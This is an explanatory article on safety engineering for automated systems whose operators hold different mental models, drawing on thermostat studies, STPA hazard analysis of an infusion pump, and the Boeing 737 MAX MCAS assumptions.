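# Designing human-machine systems that stay safe when operators hold different mental models

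## Why people who run the same machine understand it differently, and when that matters

Pilots, reactor crews, chemical plant workers and drivers of partly automated cars all work with machines that do much of the controlling themselves. An operator is anyone who controls or supervises such a system while it runs, whether a trained professional or a member of the public. Operators see little of the system's inner workings and rely on a simplified picture of how it behaves. These pictures differ from person to person, so people act differently in the same situation. Training and clear displays make the pictures more alike, but never identical, so designers also have to build the system to stay safe while they differ.

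People understand even a home thermostat differently. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton interviewed Michigan residents about their heating and found two beliefs about the dial. Under what he called the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room near the setting. Under the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows, so a higher setting should warm the house faster. One man who held the valve theory, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the dial to a gas pedal. He said that when he came into a cold house, he might turn it up high and then turn it down again after a while.

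Princeton researchers had logged the thermostat settings in 26 identical New Jersey townhouses every hour, and Kempton compared two of the households. One changed the setting when people woke, went out or ate. The other changed it at least hourly whenever anyone seemed to be awake, and its settings ranged from 61 to 85 °F over two years. Kempton thought the first household was following the feedback theory and the second the valve theory, but he could not interview the families and acknowledged that a family disagreement over the temperature might produce the same pattern.

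Yet the house ends up much the same under either belief. The furnace runs at one constant speed and cuts out when the air reaches the setting, whatever the person at the dial believes. Turning the dial to 85 does not make the furnace burn any harder, and if the person forgets to turn it back, the house heats to 85 °F and the fuel bill goes up.

It is uncertain how many people hold the valve theory. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans use at least part of it, but only two of the twelve people he questioned closely described it in full, and he relied on small surveys by others. Revell and Stanton (2014), in *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, confirmed that British householders have distinct and inaccurate ideas of how their heating works. They could classify some of these under the feedback theory but found the other thermostat theories ambiguous. Aragon, James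 and Gauthier (2022), in *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, recorded radiator settings in 47 flats for a year. In 49% of the flats, residents behaved as the feedback theory would predict, in 26.5% they followed strategies of their own, and in 24.5% they hardly touched the controls. Behaviour is an imperfect guide to belief, but it is what affects the machine, and it varied widely among these residents even though they had the same controls in the same building.

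### Four terms

A *mental model* is the simplified picture of a system that a person uses to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. It need not be a picture of the machinery. Researchers at the consultancy ShadowBox Training had to widen their definition when they studied eight control-panel operators in petrochemical plants. Their paper *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* covers how the system fails and the workarounds people use, as well as how the system works.

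A *mode* is a setting that determines how the automation responds to a given input. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives the example of the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. The autopilot could descend at a chosen vertical speed or along a chosen angle. The display read "3.3", and the crew intended 3.3 degrees, about 1,000 feet per minute. But the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, so the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

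An *automation surprise* happens when the automation does something its operator's mental model did not predict. Many are trivial. For example, Bill noticed that his parents' furnace started and stopped by itself at night, which a valve cannot do, and explained it by supposing that some thermostats are more sophisticated than others.

An *unacceptable state* is a condition of the whole system, machine and people together, that the designers have declared must not occur. Surprises and unacceptable states can each occur without the other. Bill's surprise did no harm, and a crew whose model has gone wrong may not be surprised until very late.

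### What a mental model leaves out

In *A lattice theory approach to the structure of mental models* (1990), Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied the operators of complex systems, gave a precise account of why mental models fail. He treats a model as a set of causal networks, one each for the system's purposes, mechanics and physical form. Each network is a homomorphism of the real system, which means it may merge many real conditions into one but keeps the causal links between them. For example, most people think of "the house is cold" as a single condition, although it covers a low thermostat setting, an open window and a dead furnace.

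Moray lists three sources of error. The links in the person's network may differ from those in the plant. The plant may change so that the model no longer fits. Or the person may have to work backwards through the mapping, from "cold" to its cause, and find that one item corresponds to several real conditions.

Let *h*(*s*) be the item in the operator's model that stands for the real condition *s*. The model merges two conditions when *h*(*s*₁) = *h*(*s*₂), and an operator who goes by the model alone then has no reason to act differently in them. This is harmless if one action is safe in both conditions. If no single action is safe in both, as with the two descent modes at Strasbourg, even a careful, well-rested operator will be wrong in at least one of them.

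Operators cannot avoid this by leaving nothing out of their mental models. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, present a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication. It states that any regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that it matches the system one to one. No one carries a one-to-one copy of a refinery or a flight computer, so it is useful for a designer to ask where people's models fall short of that ideal.

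Bredereke and Lankenau use an imaginary machine to show how an omission from a user's mental model can stay hidden. The machine has four modes, but the user's model of it has only three. If the user presses button *a* four times, the machine and the model give identical outputs. If the user presses *a*, *b*, *a*, *a*, the machine enters the missing mode at the second press, but its output doesn't differ from the model's until the fourth. Between those two presses, the user is wrong about the machine's state and has seen nothing to indicate it.

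### Why the omissions differ between people

People come to a machine with experience of different devices. Kempton points out that a home contains far more valves than feedback devices, so nearly everyone has a valve theory ready to apply. Professionals start from a common training course, but Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, draws on a proposal by Denis Javaux to describe how their understanding drifts away from it. Operators forget transitions they rarely meet, and they merge similar rules into one that blurs the difference. On this account, two people who trained together and then worked different shifts could end up with different gaps in their knowledge. Practice also cannot restore what operators forget about the rare cases. The National Academies' *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) notes that a supervisor of automation faces events from an enormous set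 of possibilities, most of which will never occur in the life of the system.

Asking people what they believe will reveal only part of how they understand a machine. Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, showed people data from simple processes and asked them to predict what came next. Many failed to form any working model, and many who predicted well could not describe the model they were using. More encouragingly for designers, when several models fitted the data, people tended to favour the same simple ones, so a workforce of a thousand may hold far fewer than a thousand models. The tasks were abstract, though, so the results may not hold in a control room.

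Rushby would put less weight on individual differences. He argues that most of the automation surprises in the literature come from designs so poor that "no plausible mental model can represent" them accurately. His evidence is from aircraft autopilots, where he and his colleagues found behaviour that depended on changes the pilots could not see. If he is right, some of the apparent variation between people comes from their guessing differently about something nobody could have known.

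### The requirement

*Tolerance* is the property that a system stays out of unacceptable states for every mental model in a stated range. To write it down, let

- *x*ₜ be the state of the whole system at time *t*, and *U* the set of unacceptable states;
- *M* be the set of mental models the designer undertakes to allow for;
- *D* be the range of disturbances, such as faults, weather and bad sensor readings;
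- Π*ₘ* be the actions that a person holding model *m* might take, given what the displays have shown so far;
- *f* be the machine's rule for moving from one state to the next, so that *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *d*ₜ) for an action *a*ₜ and a disturbance *d*ₜ.

From every permitted starting state, the design must then satisfy:

**for every *m* in *M*, every disturbance sequence in *D*, every choice of actions from Π*ₘ* and every time *t*: *x*ₜ is not in *U*.**

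Π*ₘ* has to be a set of actions because a person's mental model does not determine what they do. Bill believed that a high setting heats faster, but he sometimes avoided using one because it seemed sinful to him. *M* should also include people with no working model, since Kendall and Oprea found that they are common.

A claim that a design is tolerant means little until the designer has stated *M*, *D* and *U*. In the thermostat example, suppose the dial stops at 85 °F and *U* is "the heating has driven the house above 90 °F". The furnace cuts out at the setting, so no sequence of dial movements leads to *U*, and the requirement holds for feedback theorists, valve theorists and people with no theory at all. If *D* also includes a switch that sticks in the on position, the requirement fails for everyone, and no instruction about the dial will fix it. If the switch works but *U* is "the fuel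 bill exceeds the household's budget", a valve theorist who turns the dial up and forgets it can reach *U*.

### Three places to intervene

A designer can narrow *M* through training, which changes people's models, or through selection, which keeps some people away from the controls. But models are hard to change. Three people told Kempton that they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of turning up the thermostat for faster heat. Bill worked out a partial feedback theory during his interview but, by his own account, had forgotten it seven months later.

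Displays and procedures change Π*ₘ*, or what people do with the models they have. A display that shows "3.3°" and "3,300 ft/min" in plainly different forms gives even a pilot who has forgotten that there are two modes a reason to act differently in each. A written step can specify the safe action even if the reader doesn't know why it is safe. Displays can also narrow *M*. Kempton reports that when people can see the heating system operate, they arrive at the feedback theory on their own.

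The last thing a designer can change is the machine itself, *f*. One option is to make it block dangerous actions. In a robotic wheelchair that Bredereke and Lankenau describe, the safety module sets the target speed to zero when an obstacle comes dangerously close, whatever the joystick commands. Another option is to make the machine behave more simply, so that a simple model of it is correct. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) lists much the same remedies for mode errors: better mental models, better feedback, and forcing functions, which block an action until the conditions for it are right. It also includes the coordination of human and machine agents.

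Changing the machine has one large advantage over the other two approaches, which depend on knowing something about the operators. A limit that works for every possible action works for every mental model, including those the designer never thought of.

### Why the average operator misleads

Few real systems can meet the requirement absolutely, so designers often work with probabilities instead. If a share *p*ₘ of operators hold model *m*, and such an operator brings the system into *U* with probability *q*ₘ each time the situation demands a response, the overall chance of failure per demand is the sum of *p*ₘ × *q*ₘ over all models.

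Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of operators have a 0.00001 chance of failure and the other 5%, whose mental model wrongly treats two conditions as the same, have a 0.01 chance.

| Group | Share | Chance of failure per demand | Contribution | Part of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most operators | 95% | 0.00001 | 0.0000095 | about 2% |
| Operators with the faulty model | 5% | 0.01 | 0.0005 | about 98% |
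| All | 100% | | 0.0005095 | 100% |

The average failure chance, about 0.0005, is some fifty times the actual chance for the typical 95% of operators and about one-twentieth of the chance for the other 5%. Making the 95% ten times more reliable lowers the average by less than 2%, while a machine limit that cuts the minority's failure chance from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers it about 35-fold.

The average also hides how likely the same operator is to fail twice. If two demands on the same operator were independent, the chance of failing both would be 0.0005095 squared, or roughly 0.00000026. The true figure is about 0.000005, nineteen times higher, because a person whose model is wrong the first time probably still holds it the second time. A safety case that relies on giving the operator another chance needs to allow for this.

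Szalma (2009), in *Individual differences in human technology interaction*, argues that engineers should describe the systematic variation between people and use it in design as well as in hiring. The arithmetic supports this when a few mental models account for most failures. If every model carried a similar risk, designers could rely on the average.

### Differences that do no harm, and some that help

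Two operators can disagree completely about how a system works and still take the same action in every situation that matters. They can also act differently while the machine keeps the result within bounds, as with the thermostat. A vague mental model is often harmless too. If a user knows that either of two things could happen but not which, Bredereke and Lankenau do not count either outcome as a surprise, though keeping several possibilities in mind is tiring and can itself lead to mistakes. A designer can leave all of these cases alone and concentrate on the differences that lead some people, in some foreseeable disturbance, to an action that ends in *U*.

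Some differences between people's models are worth keeping. People whose models merge different conditions can notice different faults, which is one reason to have reviewers who do not all think alike. The model closest to the engineer's is also not always the best one to act on. A valve theorist turns the heating down at night because they expect a lower setting to use less fuel, and it does. The husband of one of Kempton's informants reasoned from the feedback theory that reheating the house would use more fuel than the lower setting had saved overnight. He understood the thermostat better than a valve theorist does, but his reasoning left out how a warm house loses heat. Kempton feared that if everyone adopted the feedback theory, people might waste far more energy by no longer turning the heating down at night than they would save by no longer leaving the dial too high.

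## Naming the unacceptable states and the actions that lead to them

An infusion pump, which pushes a drug from a syringe into a patient's vein at a steady rate, might let a nurse enter that rate in milligrams of drug per hour (mg/h) or millilitres of liquid per hour (mL/h). Suppose the syringe holds 5 mg of a painkiller per millilitre and the doctor has ordered 10 mg/h. A nurse who types 10 and presses start gives the ordered 10 mg/h if the pump is set to mg/h, but 50 mg/h, five times the ordered dose, if it is set to mL/h.

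Typing 10 and pressing start is right in one state of the pump and wrong in the other, so a designer has to name the state before listing the action as a human error.

Thrust reversers slow an airliner on the runway but would be disastrous in flight, so the software on the Airbus A320 blocks them in the air. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes a 1993 landing at Warsaw in which the software kept blocking them for nine seconds after touchdown. The software used two signs of landing, a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The pilots could not override it, and the aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire. Thomas uses the case to show that an accident can happen without any component failing.

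Designers who start from errors may also stop looking once they reach the operator. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a flight simulator whose brake pedals broke, although the pedals in the real aircraft did not. Pilots were pressing the simulator's pedals harder and longer than necessary because it left out the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft stops. Leveson and Thomas say the best remedy is to correct the software and give pilots the feedback they need.

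The *STPA Handbook* explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that comes from Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analyst first identifies the outcomes and states to avoid, then finds the actions that could lead to them, and only then asks why anyone would take those actions.

### Losses and hazards

The first step is to list the *losses*, which are the outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept. These include death and injury, but can also include a failed mission or a leak of private data. For the pump, one loss is enough: a patient dies or is harmed (L-1).

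The second step is to list the *hazards*, STPA's word for unacceptable states. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss when conditions outside the system are at their worst. In the handbook's example, the engineers of a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind and may not control where the nearest city is, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

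The handbook has some practical rules for writing hazards. A hazard should describe the whole system and leave out causes, which rules out "operator is distracted" and "brake failure". There should be no more than about seven to ten. The word "unsafe" should not appear, because the purpose of the hazard is to define what unsafe means. "The pump gives an unsafe dose" breaks this last rule. Suppose the doctor has set 15 mg/h as the maximum for this patient. The hazard is then:

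**H-1: The drug enters the patient at more than 15 mg/h. [L-1]**

The hazard implies a constraint that the drug must not enter the patient at more than 15 mg/h. A second constraint is that if the drug does exceed this rate, someone or something must detect the excess and stop it before it does harm. Neither constraint specifies a solution, such as an alarm or a locked keypad, because choosing one this early can lead designers to overlook a better one.

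Underdosing would have to be listed as a separate hazard, since a pump that never ran would avoid H-1. Similarly, the software at Warsaw enforced the rule against reverse thrust in the air at the expense of stopping on the runway. A real analysis of the pump would include both hazards, but H-1 is enough to show the method.

### Who controls what, and how control goes wrong

Next, the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The doctor gives the nurse an order. The nurse chooses the unit, types the rate, and starts or stops the pump, and the pump drives the syringe. The nurse gets information back from the screen and the patient. An arrow on the diagram means only that a channel exists, not that anyone has to obey the commands sent through it.

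Every controller in the diagram, human or computer, has a *process model*, a picture of the thing it controls. A person's process model is their mental model. The analyst asks what information each controller needs to do its job, and then what feedback could supply it. A brake computer that has to release the brakes briefly in a skid must detect the skid, so it needs wheel speeds. The nurse has to deliver 10 mg/h, so she or he needs to know how many milligrams are flowing per hour. If the pump's screen shows only the number typed, with the unit in small letters, it doesn't give the nurse that information when the pump is in mL/h. The analyst has then found a gap in the feedback before considering any errors.

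In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, which applies Leveson's ideas to AI, Dobbe (2022) lists four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. A person who works with an AI system also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways it could lead to a hazard:

- nobody gives it when the situation requires it;
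- someone gives it when it is wrong to do so;
- someone gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- someone stops it too soon or keeps it going too long.

The handbook calls these four categories provably complete. That is plausible, since a command is either given or not, and one that is given can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But only the categories are complete, so the analyst still has to think of the situations in which each one could happen.

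Two unsafe actions are enough for the pump:

- **UCA-1: The nurse starts the infusion at 10 while the pump is in mL/h and the order is 10 mg/h. [H-1]**
- **UCA-2: A nurse does not stop the infusion while the drug is flowing at 50 mg/h. [H-1]**

Timing matters for the second because, at 50 mg/h, the patient gets an hour's intended dose every twelve minutes. Stopping late could be almost as bad as not stopping.

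Both entries describe the true state of the pump and leave out what the nurse believes. The handbook requires this, which is particularly useful when operators hold different mental models. If the first entry read "the nurse starts the infusion, believing the pump is in mg/h", the analyst would have assumed one explanation and might never look for another.

The analyst also can't delete UCA-1 on the grounds that a colleague will probably notice. In STPA, analysts consider the worst case, so they keep an unsafe action on the list whatever safeguards exist. By contrast, Boeing's hazard classification for the 737 MAX relied on pilots responding promptly.

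### Why the action looked right

In the last step, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to the *scenarios* that could produce it. The controller may be broken, or the written procedure may leave out the case. The command may be right but have no effect, as when a nurse presses stop and the motor keeps running. The process model may also be wrong, for which the handbook gives four reasons: the feedback is false, the controller misreads or ignores accurate feedback, the feedback arrives late or never, or the design doesn't provide it.

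Thomas (2020) examines why a pilot pulled the nose up at low airspeed in the last seconds before a crash. In his analysis, the pilot believed that engine thrust was rising or would rise to match, that the automatic throttle would "wake up" if needed, and that both flight directors, which display steering guidance, were off. Thomas then identifies two gaps in the pilot's information, both of which a designer can correct. The pilot had no indication of whether his colleague's flight director was on, and he had too little feedback to tell whether the throttle would leave its holding mode.

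The basic method does not take analysts far in finding such beliefs. Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, remark that the handbook gives little guidance on how people perceive and act. Megan France tried to fill this gap in her master's thesis at MIT. France (2017) wanted an extension that engineers could use, and one that would explain why unsafe behaviour can seem appropriate at the time. Her analyst asks three questions about each unsafe action:

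1. How did the operator choose what to do?
2. What did the operator know or believe about the system?
3. How did the operator come to believe it?

*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) applies the extension to how pilots control an aircraft's pitch during stall recovery, with scenarios from the loss of Air France 447.

A fuller example is a car that parks itself. Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, a joint project by General Motors and MIT in which France took part, begin with a driver who does not brake when the computer fails to react to an obstacle. They sort the driver's possible false beliefs into three kinds:

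- about the system's state: the driver thinks parking assist is on, but it has switched itself off;
- about its behaviour: the driver thinks it will brake by itself;
- about the surroundings: the driver sees the obstacle but doesn't realise that the car will hit it.

Once an operator has chosen an action *a*, they can still be wrong about the other three terms of the rule *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *d*ₜ), which are the state *x*, how the machine responds, *f*, and the disturbance *d*. An unsafe action looks right to the operator when it would be safe if their beliefs about all three were true.

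The third question separates drivers who share the same false belief. One may not have noticed that parking assist switched itself off, while another may have noticed the change but not understood it. A louder chime might help the first driver but would do little for the second. A driver can also be right about what is happening and still not brake, perhaps because they don't know that the pedal works during automatic parking or because they are waiting for the computer to act. A driver who realises that they don't know whether someone is behind the car may look, but one who is wrongly sure that nobody is there has no reason to.

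Green and colleagues compared four versions of the system, each of which does more of the parking than the one before.

| The car handles | Unsafe actions by the driver | Unsafe actions by the computer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Steering and braking | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Steering, braking, shifting and acceleration | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| All of these, and watching for obstacles | 44 | 28 | 72 |

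These figures count the different ways to go wrong and don't measure how often each would happen, so the last version is not necessarily the most dangerous. But automating the steering, the pedals and even watching the road did not reduce the number of ways the driver could go wrong.

### Designers, operators and everyone else

Dobbe, following Leveson, distinguishes the mental models of designers, operators and the people a system affects. Designers picture the system they specified and write procedures for it. Operators depart from those procedures because they lack time, the organisation rewards something else, or experience has taught them something the designers did not know. The people affected by the system have their own ideas about what it does and how much they can rely on it.

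The pump's designer knows that it returns to mL/h whenever someone switches it on, because the designer wrote that rule. A ward nurse whose pumps run day and night may never have seen this happen. A patient who has watched three nurses silence the alarm may decide that it means nothing and not call for help.

Phillips and colleagues studied truck drivers whose ideas port managers had not planned for. When a container terminal in a Dutch port closes, managers use road signs to divert trucks to a holding area. Many drivers ignore the signs and drive to the closed terminal, where they block the road for others. The analysts used France's questions to come up with possible reasons. A driver might think the terminal was about to reopen, doubt that the holding area was the quickest way in, or remember when queuing outside was normal. The full analysis had ten constraints, 92 unsafe actions and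 more than 400 scenarios.

### The pump's table

The analysis of the pump needs to include two mental models for each unsafe action. For example, a nurse might type 10 while the pump is in mL/h. She may know about both units and remember leaving this pump in mg/h, unaware that a colleague has since switched it off and on again. Or she may come from a ward where the pumps accept only milligrams, and not know that there is a second unit.

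The nurse on the next shift finds the patient unusually drowsy and leaves the pump running. He may put the drowsiness down to the anaesthetic from that morning's operation, or he may suspect the dose but expect the pump to stop itself if the dose were too high. The pump has such a check, but it works only when the rate is in mg/h.

| True state | Unsafe action | Mental model that makes it look right | Required constraint |
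|---|---|---|---|
| Pump in mL/h, order for 10 mg/h | Nurse starts the infusion at 10 | "I left it in mg/h, so it is still in mg/h." | The pump must keep its unit until someone changes it, and make any change obvious to the next user. |
| Pump in mL/h, order for 10 mg/h | Nurse starts the infusion at 10 | "The number on a pump is always milligrams." | The pump must not start until the nurse has chosen a unit for this infusion. |
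| Drug flowing at 50 mg/h | Nurse does not stop the infusion | "He is drowsy from the anaesthetic." | The screen must show the flow in mg/h next to the patient's maximum, whichever unit the nurse used. |
| Drug flowing at 50 mg/h | Nurse does not stop the infusion | "The pump would have stopped if the dose were too high." | The pump must check the dose against the maximum in both units. |

If the designer had considered only one mental model per action, they would have missed half of these constraints. Larger letters for the unit might be enough for a nurse who knows there are two units, but a nurse who has only ever used milligrams may still overlook them.

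A designer can sometimes prevent the unacceptable state without removing the operator's confusion. Thomas (2018) gives the example of a gear lever that US regulators criticised as unintuitive and likely to leave drivers in a gear they did not intend. The Audi A8 has a similar lever, but its software sets the parking brake if the driver gets out. Some A8 drivers may still misunderstand the lever, but their mistake is much less likely to let the car roll away. The equivalent for the pump is a limit function that stops it from delivering more than 15 mg/h, whatever the nurse types.

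### How work drifts after the analysis

The table describes the ward on the day of the analysis. In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described what tends to happen afterwards. He imagined an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries. Past the first, the organisation runs out of money; past the second, the staff have more work than they can bear; and past the third, the work falls below an acceptable standard and accidents follow. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff look for easier ways of working to stay away from the second. Both push the work towards the third, which is hard to see because most shortcuts do no harm on most days.

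Dobbe reports that Rasmussen thought this movement was predictable and therefore manageable. Rasmussen found that safety defences tend to wear away where the pressure to save money dominates, and that investigators often conclude that an accident had been "waiting for its release".

The constraint that the nurse must choose a unit before each infusion can lose its effect over time. In the first week, nurses read the question, but after several hundred infusions in mg/h, they may press the top button without looking. The pump is unchanged, so *f* in the tolerance requirement stays the same, but Π*ₘ*, the actions a person with a given mental model might take, has changed.

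So the designer needs to record the assumptions about people behind each constraint and, for each assumption, choose a sign that it is failing, known in STPA as a leading indicator. The pump could log how long nurses take to answer the question about units. If most of them answer in a fraction of a second, they are not reading it. A departure from procedure may also be an improvement, since operators sometimes find safer ways of working than the designers did. In either case, the analyst should revisit the table.

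### Can the list ever be complete?

Harel (2026), a consultant, argues that STPA still assumes designers can identify most hazardous scenarios in advance, and that distributed systems of people and machines are becoming too complex for this. The objection is strongest for mental models, because the analyst has to imagine what other people might believe.

The port study shows that the results depend heavily on which questions analysts ask and who answers them. The analysts worked from documents and three interviews with two representatives of port management. They had not yet interviewed any drivers, so their 400 scenarios were educated guesses about what drivers think. When they re-examined one unsafe action using questions from a different theory of cognition, they found motives they had missed. For example, a driver might go to the terminal just to see whether it was really closed.

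In the thesis *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, Harrington (2025) warns that analysts with little background in human factors, the study of how people interact with the systems they use, may miss critical unsafe interactions. Harrington gives them a step-by-step process for finding scenarios that involve people and demonstrates it on over-the-counter laboratory tests in the United States.

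The direct way to measure how much the lists depend on the analyst would be to have several teams analyze the same design separately and compare their lists. Published applications usually report one team's work, so nobody can say with confidence how far STPA teams agree. Much of the evaluation also comes from people close to the method. France and Harrington both wrote their theses under Leveson. Thomas, who co-wrote *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) for the US Federal Aviation Administration, also wrote the handbook's chapter on how to carry out an analysis.

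STPA's defenders can fairly reply that the handbook tells analysts to revise the list as they learn more, and that the design can work even if the list of beliefs is incomplete. In the port study, 29 measures addressed all the scenarios the analysts had found. Two teams could disagree about what drivers or nurses are thinking and still arrive at the same constraint, and the 15 mg/h limit does not depend on the list of beliefs.

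But the limit works only if the pump's information is correct. If a pharmacist fills a syringe at 10 mg/mL and the pump still has 5 mg/mL on record, the pump will hold the flow to 3 mL/h, which it calculates as 15 mg/h, but the patient will receive 30 mg/h.

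## Deciding what operators can be expected to know and do

If a pharmacist fills a syringe at twice the strength the pump has on record, the pump's own limit cannot protect the patient, so somebody has to notice the overdose and stop it. A safety analysis might say only, "The nurse will notice and stop the infusion." This is a *response assumption*, a statement of what operators will notice, decide and do, and how fast. Nobody could check this one because it sets no time limit, and a nurse who stopped the pump after three hours would still have done what it says.

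A version that people can check has six parts. For the pump, with figures invented for illustration, it might read:

- cue: the patient is hard to wake;
- interpretation: the nurse suspects the painkiller and doesn't put it down to the morning's anaesthetic;
- action: the nurse presses stop, then calls the doctor;
- time: within ten minutes of the patient becoming hard to wake;
- other load: the nurse has five other patients, and another pump's alarm is sounding;
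- share: at least 95% of the nurses who work on the ward, including agency nurses on their first shift.

A hospital can simulate this situation, count how many nurses succeed, and see at which step the others fail. The individual steps matter because small failure rates at each one add up. Suppose 95% of nurses notice the cue, 95% of those interpret it correctly, 95% of those choose the right action, and 95% of those finish in time. Then only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of nurses stop the overdose in time.

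The 19% failure rate is the *q* in the sum of *p*ₘ × *q*ₘ, and a designer has to estimate *q* separately for each mental model. A nurse who has never seen a pump deliver the wrong dose may do much worse on the interpretation than on anything else.

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, an industry body, wants aircraft makers to work in a similar way. In *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), the association's human factors group calls for a way to document, trace and validate what manufacturers assume about recognition, response time, workload, procedures, actions and errors. The group also wants manufacturers to consider the training crews need and the conditions in which a failure may occur, and to test each assumption both alone and with the other flight deck systems running.

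### Why trained people end up knowing different things

Pilots, nurses and reactor crews all start with a course, but the syllabus is not a reliable list of what they know because, as Rushby describes, experience simplifies what they learned. Denis Javaux calls forgetting rarely met rules *frequential simplification* and merging similar ones *inferential simplification*.

Nurses can easily forget or merge two of the infusion pump's rules. The pump keeps its unit when paused but returns to mL/h when switched off and on. A nurse whose pumps run day and night may forget the second rule. Another may merge the two, since pausing and switching off both stop the drug, and conclude that the pump keeps its settings after any stop. A nurse who has forgotten the rule may feel unsure and look at the screen, but one who has merged the rules has a definite, wrong answer and so has less reason to look.

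Chance makes these gaps differ between people. If a condition occurs on one flight in *N*, the probability that a pilot has never met it in *n* flights is (1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ. For a condition that occurs once in 1,000 flights, 67% of pilots with 400 flights will never have met it, against about 14% of those with 2,000. If it occurs once in 100,000 flights, 98% of pilots with 2,000 flights will never have met it. Experience therefore teaches people about moderately rare conditions, at different times for different people, but almost nothing about very rare ones.

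Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, examined the effect of experience on airline pilots who used a flight management system, the computer that guides an aircraft along a programmed route. One study covered pilots' experiences of the system in service, and the other was an experiment on how pilots understood it and kept track of it. Sarter and Woods found that pilots became proficient in standard operations through ground training and then airline flying. But even pilots with considerable experience had trouble following what the system was doing in certain situations and had gaps in their understanding of how its functions fitted together. Sarter and Woods attributed these problems partly to interfaces that hid the system's workings. Javaux later tried to explain the results, and Rushby suggests using the two processes in Javaux's explanation to generate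 realistic mental models by computer.

The gaps also depend heavily on the situation. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe had 202 airline pilots explain five events in which aircraft automation had behaved unexpectedly. The proportion who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event. A designer therefore can't use these results as a general level of pilot knowledge that would apply to a new function. The figures also don't measure how many pilots would have acted wrongly, since people can often do the right thing without being able to explain why it works. But if a safe response to the hardest event had depended on a full explanation, about four in five pilots would have lacked it.

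### When the operator is a member of the public

Airlines can find out what their pilots know. They can require a course, check pilots in a simulator and keep anyone off the roster until they pass. A car maker has much less control over who uses its driver-assistance system. The first owner may have learned about it from a salesperson and the second owner from the first, while a friend who borrows the car may have had no instruction at all.

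The car maker also has less evidence for estimating the share of operators who will respond correctly. The General Motors and MIT analysis of automated parking identifies which false beliefs a designer should look for, but it doesn't measure how many drivers hold each one.

Drivers may not apply even basic knowledge to an automated feature. They all know that the brake pedal slows the car, but some may not know that it still works while the car is parking itself. For a system sold to the public, the safe assumption is therefore that drivers have had no instruction in it. A designer can assume more knowledge in professional operators, but needs evidence of what they were taught, how recently they used it, and the circumstances in which they last demonstrated it.

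### What Boeing assumed about pilots

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part because the aircraft was American, and it also examined how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had come to approve the design. The NTSB reported its findings in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

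The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS activated only with the autopilot off and the flaps up, when either of two sensors gave an angle of attack above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse it with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the angle still read too high, MCAS acted again five seconds later, so one sensor with a false high reading could trigger it repeatedly.

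Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it shouldn't, even to its full authority. It told the NTSB that it had relied on assumptions about pilots, including these four:

- Pilots readily recognise a control input that they did not command and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
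- The pilot acts immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised to deal with the failure.

Boeing said that it made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance.

On this basis, Boeing rated the failure as "major". It defined a major hazard as one that had a remote probability and could reduce control or redundancy, or add to the crew's workload. The more severe categories are "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. If Boeing had expected some crews not to respond in time, it would have had to consider a higher rating, and therefore stricter requirements for everything that supported MCAS.

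In a 2019 presentation to the NTSB, Boeing explained the rating in more detail. It said pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the control column getting heavier. They could return to level flight with the column alone or with trim. If the nose-down inputs continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it, which is to hold the column firmly, switch off the autopilot and automatic throttle, use two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric trim, and trim by hand.

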